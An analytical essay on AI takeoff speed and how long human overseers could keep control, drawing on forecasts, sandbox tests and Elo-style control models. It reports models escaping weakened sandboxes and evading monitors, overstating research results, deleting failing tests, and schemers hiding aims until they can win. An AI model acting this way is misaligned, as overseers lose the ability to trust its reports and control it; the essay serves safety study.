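*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can substitute for computing power, and its two models give opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour substitutes easily enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible. In the other, which accounts for how large the leading models have become, it does not. The difference depends on whether small experiments are enough. Clever researchers can learn a lot with little computing power if a technique that works on a tiny model also works on a huge one. But if they have to test it near full size, being clever won't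 let them run many more tests.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. It found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. But human researchers made those advances when computing power was growing quickly, and they had little reason to look for improvements that didn't need it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that uses more thinking and less computing power.

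The acceleration can stop even under a milder formula with no ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the case where computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third. Eight times as much labour only doubles the output, and the effective return to research falls to about a third. An *r* of 1.2 would become 0.4, and at that value the table shows ten doublings taking 1,500 years. In practice computing power would keep growing, so progress would continue, but chip supply, rather than the software loop, would set the pace.

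Even with a hard ceiling on the speed of research, progress could still be worryingly fast. At 30 times today's speed, research would deliver a year's progress every twelve days.

### What the AI Futures Project expects

The most detailed public forecast of takeoff is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which follows a leading AI company through several milestones:

- An automated coder can replace the company's entire coding staff.
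- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the company's AI research, with judgment as good as that of its best human researcher.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.
- A superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually every cognitive task.

An AI that can do the coder's job but not yet the researcher's mostly lacks "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Taste matters more as coding gets easier, because a company short of computing power gains little from writing code faster but a lot from wasting fewer experiments.

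The model therefore estimates whether improvements in taste alone could keep accelerating once humans are out of the loop. In its median case they slow down, with each doubling of research speed taking 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8 in the simple model above. But 38% of the simulations accelerate. In 17% of them, each doubling takes at most 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an *r* of 2 or more and is about as aggressive as the assumptions behind *AI 2027*.

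With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These figures count from the automated coder, which may arrive well before AI matches people at everything else, so a takeoff counted from human-level AI would be shorter.

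The best-known figures for a fast takeoff come from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario. In its September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed, which is as much thinking as 15 million people could do without sleeping. Because the copies are short of computing power for experiments, they speed up algorithmic research only about 50 times compared with humans alone, making a year's worth of progress every week.

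The AI Futures Project has since revised the dates in both directions. Its December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model used for the scenario. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. In August the group judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

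The August revision also added the time needed to train a new AI, which the forecasting model had left out. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because a better training method has no effect until someone trains a new model with it. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 takes around three weeks to train on much of the company's hardware. If researchers were making a year of progress each week, they would have three years of further improvements waiting by the time the model was ready. To allow for delays that nobody has thought of yet, Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the forecasting model, assumes, with 25% probability, that getting from an automated coder to a top-expert-dominating AI takes at least six months.

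Forecasts of when takeoff begins are no more certain. Kokotajlo's simplest method starts from a current coding speed-up of 2, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder when the speed-up reaches 20. That would take about 21 months from August 2026, putting it in spring 2028. If the current speed-up were 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, the same method would give spring 2030. An older version extrapolated the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one uncertain setting in that version could move its forecast from 2028 to 2049.

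Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged that three methods give nearly the same date. The methods are less independent than they look, since the same people chose the settings for all three, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced it. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

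### What thinking cannot replace

Much of the case for slower growth is that intelligence alone can't settle some questions, because they require physical experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Greater intelligence alone could not have confirmed the prediction in 1965, because detecting the particle required a machine that nobody had built yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts very rapid progress overall, but acknowledges that it would be slower in fields such as drug development, where experiments are expensive or take a long time.

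The time it takes to build factories is another limit. If the software loop runs out of computing power, further gains depend on making more chips, which requires building plants, installing machinery and supplying electricity. AI could speed up all of these, and Lifland thinks even a year might be enough for it to make a substantial difference. But if a factory's designers thought 50 times faster, construction wouldn't speed up by as much.

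Other obstacles are harder to foresee. AI may run short of good training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would slow an intelligence explosion rather than stop it, because better software includes methods that learn more from less data. Today's systems seem weak at that kind of learning. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test built on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to improve from its own experience. Chan and colleagues add "integration frictions", the ordinary difficulty of fitting a new tool into an organisation's work. These frictions can make a system that scores well on tests much less useful in practice.

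A paper from November 2026 turns the point about experiments into a formal argument. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models discovery as a series of tests. Some share *q* of the available ideas would lead to progress. With probability *β* an agent picks the best of them, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive test is

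*β* + (1 − *β*) × *q*

In this model, intelligence means having a high *β*. If half of all ideas are good, a superintelligent agent with a *β* of 0.9 makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary agent with a *β* of 0.1, because the ordinary agent often finds good ideas by chance. If one idea in a hundred is good, the superintelligent agent progresses 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

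Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff. Great intelligence gives a large advantage only where most ideas fail, and in the physical world those problems require slow experiments. Where most ideas work, progress may be quick, but intelligence contributes little to it. Uncertainty makes intelligence useful but also limits it, because an agent that always picked correctly would have to know the results of tests that nobody had run. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always picked correctly needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

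As that last comparison shows, the dilemma doesn't apply when tests are quick. A search can then include many bad ideas and still finish soon, so the large advantage and the short timescale occur together. Luuk accepts this and treats purely digital domains as an exception. The exception is a very big one for takeoff, because improving AI software is mostly digital work, such as testing new training methods on computers.

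Those tests can still be slow, though, because a training run can take weeks even if it happens entirely inside a data centre. How far the dilemma applies to AI research therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small, quick runs, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

The paper has other limits as evidence about takeoff. Its argument starts with an agent that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't model how long the agent took to get there. The ceiling of 9 also depends on the chosen values of *β*, and would be 100 against an ordinary agent with a *β* of 0.009. Luuk gives a good reason to doubt that a new superintelligence could invent nanotechnology over a weekend, but an AI could still get far ahead of its overseers at programming, planning and persuasion without building anything.

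### What the evidence shows so far

Progress on broad tests is fast and has recently sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record by five points. At the earlier rate, a gain of that size would have taken about four months.

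A single jump in scores is weak evidence of the trend. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus a score of 126.5 almost a year later. Someone looking at the index in early 2024 could have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, shortly before it sped up again.

AI's ability to do paid work has also grown quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

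Models do much worse at inventing new training methods, the skill that matters most for the loop. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results show little about whether they could have invented it.

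None of the scores measures how fast a takeoff would be, so the mix of high and low scores does not support a forecast of moderate speed.

The Epoch index tracks the combined effect of better software and more computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the computing power used in training runs was growing about 4.5-fold each year, on top of the gains in software. A company can raise the index by spending more on chips, even if AI isn't speeding up AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in computing power, or an equivalent improvement in software, adds the same number of points to the index. Under that model, a steady 14 points a year is ordinary exponential growth. Growing investment could produce it whether *r* is 0.7 or 2, because AI has so far added only modestly to human researchers' work.

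For the same reason, a loop may give little warning before it accelerates. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts that the coding speed-up will look exponential for some time and grow faster than that only as the automated coder gets close.

The Remote Labor Index covers freelance work, little of which is AI research. Its score could also climb quickly because many projects happened to be just too hard for last year's models. As the score nears 100%, its growth has to slow, even if AI systems keep improving at the same rate.

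Epoch AI's research test comes closest to testing the loop, but it covers one task on a small budget, and Anthropic has already replaced one of the two models with Fable 5.2. Low scores on it suggest that AI couldn't run the loop without people in autumn 2026. They don't show how long AI will take to learn to do so, or how quickly research would go afterwards. A system that reached 100% would have matched one human invention, and *r* determines whether the next invention would then take less time or more.

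Ho and Whitfill want laboratories to measure these things directly. For example, a company could randomly assign its research teams different computing budgets and compare their progress. If the teams with few chips kept up, that would be evidence that AI labour can make up for scarce computing power, and a fast takeoff would look more likely. If they fell far behind, scarce computing power would look like a strong brake on progress. The company would have to repeat the experiment as AI took over the teams' work, since a result for human researchers might not hold for 300,000 fast copies of an AI.

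## What the human-governed period buys

Time under human rule is valuable only if people use it to learn or build something. A committee that spent five years in control just approving requests would be little better off than one that kept control for a month. Supporters hope to find faults in weak systems before strong ones exist, and to do safety research with AI help. They also want time to train the overseers, develop laws and institutions, and gather evidence about how far to trust the AI.

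### Finding faults while the system is weak

Developers can study and retrain a system that can't escape or fight back. Anthropic describes one such process on its alignment research blog. Developers audit a model at several points in training, using many methods in parallel, including some that examine its internal workings. If they see signs of misalignment, they try to identify the cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, and try again until the model appears well aligned. If their attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why the problem looks intractable.

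That last step matters because an imperfect audit lets through the flaws it can't detect. Suppose an audit catches 90% of flawed models and never rejects a sound one. If half of all attempts produce a flawed model, about 9% of the models that pass will be flawed. If nine attempts in ten do, 47% of the models that pass the same audit will be flawed. A company that passes an audit on its tenth attempt should trust the result less than one that passes on its first.

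Repairs also take time. If each round of retraining took three weeks, a month would allow one round and a year would allow seventeen.

The clearest measured improvement so far comes from Anthropic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes tests in a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests.

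This is good evidence that developers can reduce a fault they can measure. The rate fell to about a thirteenth in five months, while the models became more capable. But the test measured how often a model chose to cross the boundary, not how well it could do so. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at getting out unnoticed when it tried.

The remaining 3.1% would also matter a great deal if a single lapse were enough for humans to lose control. Over a hundred independent scenarios of this kind, the system would have a 96% chance of crossing the boundary at least once. Four more improvements of the same size would reduce the rate to roughly one in a million, but at five months each they would take twenty months, longer than an entire fast takeoff. Nobody has a good reason to expect such regular progress. Some of the measured improvement may also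 not carry over to real use, because Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models.

Neither Mythos model could have won a contest with its overseers, so the tests can't show how a system that could win would behave.

### Research with AI help

Overseers can also use a weak system to help work out how to control stronger ones. The *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft plan, co-written by Ryan Greenblatt, for a responsible company that leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. By default, the company would keep improving its AI until it was capable enough to take over AI research and safety work if it could be trusted. The company would then pause and spend most of its lead making the AI trustworthy. A later pause yields more research per month because the AI helping with it is more capable.

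A pause can gain only a limited amount of safety research. Suppose a company can pause for six months, and a quarter of the research has to go at human speed because people must understand the results before they rely on them. If AI does the rest three times as fast, the pause yields 12 months of research at the old pace. It yields 18 months if AI does the rest ten times as fast, 23 months at a hundred times, and never more than 24. The draft plan similarly argues that beyond a certain level, smarter AIs wouldn't speed up the research because they would have to wait for people to understand it.

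AI also helps most with work that is easy to check. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 models wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in computer-checkable form in 30 hours. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. When METR (2026) gave the earlier Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

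Safety research needs a lot of that kind of judgment. A researcher looking for a hidden goal has to decide what would count as a sign of it, and no proof checker can verify that the choice was right. If AI speeds up the design of stronger systems more than it speeds up safety research, the overseers could get much more research help and still fall behind.

### Practice and preparation

Overseers improve with practice only if they find out when they were wrong. Planted proposals with known flaws would give them that feedback, but measuring an overseer's skill takes many cases. An overseer who judges 21 of 30 planted cases correctly is probably doing better than chance, since random guessing would score that well only about 2% of the time. At one case a week, the test takes seven months. A committee that expected a fast takeoff would need to start testing before the takeoff began, or work through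 several cases a week.

The overseers' practice at holding emergency meetings, questioning safety cases and listening to engineers' concerns would probably still be useful with stronger systems. Their skill at spotting the current model's mistakes may not be, because the next model will make different ones.

Laws and institutions need time for more ordinary reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine as an example. A key US meeting on its emergency authorisation took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice. If AI made research 50 times faster, a 15-day notice period would cover about two years of progress at the old pace.

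A legislature could shorten that period in advance. The paper also recommends building AI tools for collective decisions before anyone needs them in a crisis, and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. These measures take years, but most don't require a better understanding of how to align a superintelligence. They are among the safest uses of early time because they would still have some value if the technical research failed.

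### Grounds for more trust, or less

In its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5 in the weakened sandbox, but Anthropic still rated the risk as low, according to Pogorelec.

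The period is supposed to produce changes of mind like this one. The evidence changed Anthropic's stated estimate, but the company still released the 5.1 models. A committee could decide beforehand how to respond to a worse estimate, for example by narrowing the AI's permissions until the estimate improved.

Justifying extra trust takes far more evidence. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble the situation that matters, and a system that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass all 30,000.

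### One attempt at the step that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that lessons from weak AI systems may fail when people most need them. While an AI is too weak to take over, people survive its failures and can learn from them, but once it is strong enough, a failure could leave nobody in a position to try again. All the lessons therefore come from weaker systems and have to work the first time on a stronger one.

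Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with landing a spacecraft on Mars. Before the craft enters the Martian atmosphere, engineers can only approximate the conditions it will face, and something they hadn't anticipated seems to have destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. NASA could try again, and its Phoenix lander landed successfully in 2008. But if the first failure of a superintelligence disempowered humanity, people couldn't try again.

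The argument depends on how many important things change at once. Suppose 24 things differ between the last system that was too weak to take over and the first that could. For example, the stronger system might understand its overseers better, or earlier AIs might have written most of its code. Researchers have noticed 12 of these differences emerging in weaker models and imagined six more, but they have missed the other six. If each missed difference has a 10% chance of defeating their safety methods, the chance that at least one does is 47%. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 6%. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect surprises, but it's much harder to say how dangerous each one would be.

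Critics point out that the argument can conflate the claim that people have to get the first dangerous system right with the claim that earlier experiments teach them little about how to do it. The first may be true even if the second is false. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tried it there. To show that a safety method will fail on a stronger system, you have to identify what about that system would make the method fail.

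A scheming AI, meaning one that hides its aims while it waits for a chance to pursue them, behaves well because it would lose a contest for control. It therefore has a reason to change its behaviour once it could win, which is when its good record would be least reliable as a guide. If an AI isn't scheming, gaining the ability to take over might not change its behaviour much. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people can find and remove scheming before the AI is strong enough to act on it.

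A slower takeoff makes that easier. If AIs about as capable as human experts exist for two or three years before anything far more capable, people can study when scheming appears and test ways to prevent it. They can also use those AIs for research and to guard against stronger systems. Each new system would differ less from the last, and the previous generation could help more. One critic guesses that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. People would also have more time in which a misaligned system might try something and fail, which would warn them.

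However, the untested step remains at any speed of takeoff. Defenders of the argument imagine a dragon growing up in a city. Whether it takes a day or a decade to become powerful enough to burn the city down, what its keepers learned from the hatchling has to hold for the adult. A small gain in ability could also change an AI's behaviour a great deal if it turned a likely defeat into a likely victory.

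Defenders also doubt that companies would use the extra time well. They note that a model has already deleted tests it couldn't pass instead of fixing the code, and that development continued. This worry about companies is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the lessons would fail to carry over. A slow takeoff might give a society time to prepare well for its one attempt, but an impatient society could waste that time.

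### Would an aligned superintelligence still absorb power?

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is more pessimistic about control. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he called for people to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. His later paper, *Control Inversion* (2025), says that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that this level of control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable.

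Part of the case is that a superintelligence would be a faster and more strategic opponent than the people trying to control it. Aguirre also thinks that control would fail even if the system were perfectly aligned, and illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the company's speed. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, the company gets through several working weeks whenever the executive sleeps. At that ratio, an eight-hour night is 400 hours for the company, or ten forty-hour weeks. Well-meaning staff start working around the executive because they can't keep waiting.

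For everyday decisions, this seems right. If an AI made a million choices a day and the fifteen overseers reviewed twenty of them, people would be making almost none of the decisions. But the overseers don't need to make most decisions to keep control of the gravest ones. Under a continue rule, an aligned and corrigible AI would stop when its permission ran out and wait for ten votes, however long that took. The company in the analogy works around its chief executive because its staff care more about getting on with the work than about getting permission, a priority a corrigible AI would not share.

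Overseers could still have trouble knowing what to ask for. Conitzer explores this by imagining humans aligned to ants. An ant colony might be able to ask its human helpers for food, but it couldn't ask them to move a planned road, because it doesn't know what a road is or who plans one. Human concepts might be similarly inadequate for guiding a superintelligence, even one that wanted to help. The AI would have to interpret what the overseers wanted, and its interpretation could matter more than their vote.

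If a rival's AI didn't wait for its overseers, an AI that did could fall ten weeks of work behind each night while its overseers slept. They might soon tell it to carry on without them. They would be giving up power by choice, but they could end up with as little as if they had lost it against their will. Aguirre lists competition and economic pressure as a separate obstacle to control, and it would apply to I. J. Good's machines as much as to a modern company's. If the AI is corrigible, competition looks like a more serious obstacle than the difference in speed, because the AI would wait for slow overseers unless they told it not to. Competition may also be easier to deal with, though, because an agreement between rivals could reduce the pressure to delegate but couldn't make people think 50 times faster.

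Aguirre allows that there might be a technical route to a controlled superintelligence. Developers would have to use formally verified systems, whose properties they can prove mathematically, and expand the systems' capabilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require reversing current priorities almost completely.

Most of the argument is also about superintelligence, and people could learn a lot before one existed. Aguirre expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be much faster than most people assume, which would leave little time for that learning. The conclusion that human rule achieves nothing useful therefore depends on a fast takeoff. If the step took four years, the period of human rule could be useful even if Aguirre is right about how it ends.

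### How much time is enough?

Estimates run from a month to a decade or more, partly because they measure different things. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how much of a lead over rivals AIs would need after people had handed them nearly all the work of managing AI risks. It estimates that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of success with a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

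A good start requires AIs that are not scheming and that are wise and competent at work people can't easily check. They must also make their successors more trustworthy than themselves, so that mistakes shrink from one generation to the next. According to the post, a rushed handover would pose huge risks, and more time would be much better.

The lead these AIs need depends on how much extra work it takes to keep each new generation trustworthy. Suppose an improvement in capability takes a month of the AIs' full effort. If keeping the result trustworthy takes another two months, the AIs need a two-month lead over a rival that skips the safety work. If it takes another ten months, they need a ten-month lead. Redwood Research thinks the extra work could be negligible or as much as ten times the work of improving capability.

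People would need longer to reach a good start in the first place. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report the view that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Greenblatt sorts the possibilities into four plans by who is willing to slow down.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rival governments, under a strong international agreement | About ten years |
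| B | The US government, which protects its companies' lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, without much government help | 1 to 12 months |
| D | A few concerned staff at a company that is mostly unwilling | Little or none |

Plan A is close to the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Rodriguez and Cox, that proposal lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Yudkowsky and Soares want development to stop, so even ten years might not be enough for them.

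The *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* says that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because a company with a lead of a few months doesn't have the resources for a high degree of safety. Under Plan D, the safety team can't stop the company from training stronger systems, so the team may have to finish its most basic work with a more dangerous AI than it would have chosen.

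Whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human mind on a computer, would take longer than Plan C allows, but it could let human-derived overseers think at AI speed. That would directly address Aguirre's slow-executive problem. Greenblatt guesses, with great uncertainty, that it would take three to five years, with powerful AIs doing much of the work and possibly trillions of dollars in funding. That might just fit within a slow takeoff, if governments were willing to pay for it.

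None of these figures is a measurement, and they conflict less than they seem to. Greenblatt's one month begins after people have built AIs they can trust, and most of the ten years in Plan A would be spent reaching that point. A committee that heard only the one-month figure might conclude it could start late.

### How people could waste the time

A company can most easily waste its lead by using it to make the AI more capable. If it has a six-month lead and gives a tenth of its research effort to safety, it gets the equivalent of about 18 days of full-effort safety work. The draft plan for Plan C predicts that companies will push capability past the point where they should pause, and will gradually lose track of the work instead of deciding when to hand it over.

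A company can also cancel out a safety gain by relaxing its precautions. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous version in early tests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Blocking fewer harmless requests is a benefit, but a company that widened its AI's permissions after every safety improvement would end up with a more capable AI and as much risk as before.

Success can make people careless as well. Before January 1986, NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing one. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights, but the shuttles returned safely, and managers came to accept the damage. On the twenty-fifth flight, a seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle as low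 as 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. By the 3/*n* rule, 24 safe flights could show only that the chance of a loss was below about 12%.

AI companies could make the same mistake with a run of incidents that each do little damage. Anthropic's higher risk rating suggests that it has taken its own incidents seriously so far. Continuing to do so will be harder after a few years without a disaster, especially if each precaution costs money.

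Dependence on AI can grow even if everyone stays careful. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes how people could lose influence without any AI trying to seize power. As machines outcompete people at economic work, decision-making, art and even companionship, people have less reason to rely on one another. Institutions that no longer need human workers or advice may also have less reason to respond to what humans want.

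A longer human-governed period therefore has risks as well as benefits. Over ten years, researchers might learn far more about the AI, but hospitals, banks and armies might also lose the ability to work without it, which would make it much harder to turn off.

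## How long control lasts at different speeds

A small model can combine the overseers' skill, the speed of AI progress and the length of the decision cycle. The model is only an illustration. Its numbers are assumptions, because nobody has measured how good a committee would be at catching a dangerous AI or how quickly the committee would fall behind.

The model borrows the Elo formula from Engels and colleagues, but the rest is not theirs. Suppose that when takeoff begins, the overseers and their tools are 400 points better at catching dangerous conduct than the AI is at hiding it, so they win 91% of contests. Each month the AI gains *v* points, and the overseers gain *u* points through learning and better tools. After *t* months their lead is

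400 − (*v* − *u*) × *t*

Let us say that the overseers lose control when the lead reaches zero and they win only half of their contests. The control window, in months, is then

400 / (*v* − *u*)

If *u* is at least as large as *v*, the lead never shrinks and the window never closes.

The table relates points to takeoff by assuming that the AI must gain 600 points at this task to get from human level to superintelligence. It also assumes a decision cycle of one month.

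| AI's gain per month (*v*) | Length of takeoff | Control window if the overseers learn nothing | Decisions in that window | Control window if they gain 8 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 40 months | 40 | 200 months |
| 25 | 2 years | 16 months | 16 | About 24 months |
| 200 | 3 months | 2 months | 2 | About 2.1 months |
| 1,600 | 11 days | About a week | 0 | About a week |

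In the fastest case, a committee with a monthly cycle loses control before it completes one decision. If it could decide and act within a day, it would have time for seven decisions.

The 50% cutoff is arbitrary. After twice the window, the odds have reversed and the overseers win 9% of contests. If the cutoff were 75%, every window would be about half as long.

Real data give only a vague idea of *v*. One source is the public ranking of chatbots by users' votes, which uses an Elo-type scale. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) puts the top score in March 2026 at 1,503, and Arena (2026), which runs the ranking, listed a top score of 1,527 on 22 November. The top score therefore rose about three points a month, and at that rate a 400-point lead would last about eleven years. But the ranking measures which answers people like rather than how capable a model is. Anthropic's Fable 5.2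 scored one point less than the older Opus 4.6, even though it had just set a record on Epoch AI's index.

UK AISI's sandbox tests are closer to what a committee would care about. Undetected escapes rose from less than 15% of attempts to 45%, so the monitor's lead fell from at least 300 Elo points to about 35. If this took a year, the AI gained at least 22 points a month on the monitor, and if it took five months, at least 53. These figures are a poor basis for a forecast because they come from one monitor in one weak sandbox, but they suggest that *v* could be much higher for escaping detection than for pleasing users.

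### What experience adds

If overseers improve by 8 points a month through experience, the window of control in the slowest takeoff becomes five times as long. The same learning adds seven and a half months to the 16-month window, two and a half days to the two-month window, and less than an hour to the shortest. It helps more in a slow takeoff because it offsets most of the AI's progress, whereas in a fast takeoff it offsets almost none.

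Takeoff speed affects whether the overseers are still in control when superintelligence arrives only if they improve along the way. If they learn nothing, the AI is 200 points ahead by then at every speed, and they win 24% of contests. If they gain 8 points a month, they win 83% after a five-year takeoff, 49% after two years, 27% after three months and 24% after eleven days.

The overseers could also get worse as they rely more on AI. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. If the overseers lost 5 points a month, the 40-month window would shrink to 27 months, but the one-week window would barely change.

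A supporter of the committee could object that *u* should rise with *v* because, although human experience builds up at human speed, faster AI progress could also produce better checking tools sooner. Chan and colleagues compare this with high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. If the overseers' tools improved at 80% of the AI's pace, every window would be five times as long, and the week-long window would grow to more than five weeks.

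Using AI to help the overseers judge a superintelligence's work is the most promising way for them to keep control in a fast takeoff, and some of the tools exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a weaker judge assesses a stronger AI's answers better after a debate than from the answers alone. The paper also cites evidence that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics sometimes invent problems.

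Nobody knows whether such tools could keep up. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model a race in which a fixed share of AI labour works on oversight and the rest on capability. Whether oversight keeps pace in the long run depends on the returns to labour in each field and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The size of the share affects this only in one borderline case. In one of their examples, oversight keeps falling further behind even though its share of the labour approaches 100% and capability grows only exponentially. They caution that the ratio of oversight to capability may not measure whether oversight is adequate, and that more oversight work could still gain useful time.

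The overseers may also have some influence over *v*, because it measures how fast the AI improves at defeating a particular check. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that *v* would be close to zero in debate but well above *u* in the search for hidden flaws in code. A committee that could turn its questions into something like a debate would keep its lead for longer, though not every question about a superintelligence can be put in that form.

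### When one defeat is enough

The analysis so far allows the overseers to lose a contest and carry on. If a single undetected act could end human control, they would have to win every contest. With a constant 400-point lead, they would win ten independent contests in a row only 39% of the time.

The slowest window fits forty monthly contests. To have a 90% chance of winning all forty, the overseers would need a 99.7% chance of winning each one. That requires a lead of about 1,030 points, 630 more than they start with.

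Engels and colleagues propose a "control half-life" for this situation. If a contest happens every *τ* months and the overseers lose each one with probability *p*, the chance that they have kept control after *t* months is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*)

and the half-life is the time at which this reaches 50%. With monthly contests and a constant 400-point lead, it is just over seven months. An 800-point lead gives nearly six years, and 1,200 points gives about 58 years.

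Engels and colleagues call *p* the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. In an apocryphal story, he supported the first nuclear test after estimating that it had less than a 3 in 100,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere. The overseers would need a lead of about 1,800 points to be that safe in a single contest.

In the control-window model, the lead also shrinks between contests. In the next table, contests happen monthly, starting at month 0, and any defeat ends control permanently.

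| AI's gain per month | Overseers' gain per month | Control window | When the chance of having won every contest falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never closes | Month 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 200 months | Month 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 months | Month 6 |
| 25 | 0 | 16 months | Month 5 |
| 200 | 0 | 2 months | Month 2 |
| 1,600 | 0 | About a week | Month 1 |

A slow takeoff alone is unlikely to keep the overseers in control. They run a 9% risk in the first month, so they will probably lose within seven months even if the AI stops improving. The learning that extended the window from 40 months to 200 now adds only one month. Even overseers who gained 20 points on the AI every month would have only a 41% chance of never losing. They would need a much larger lead at the start, or fewer occasions on which a single failure could be fatal.

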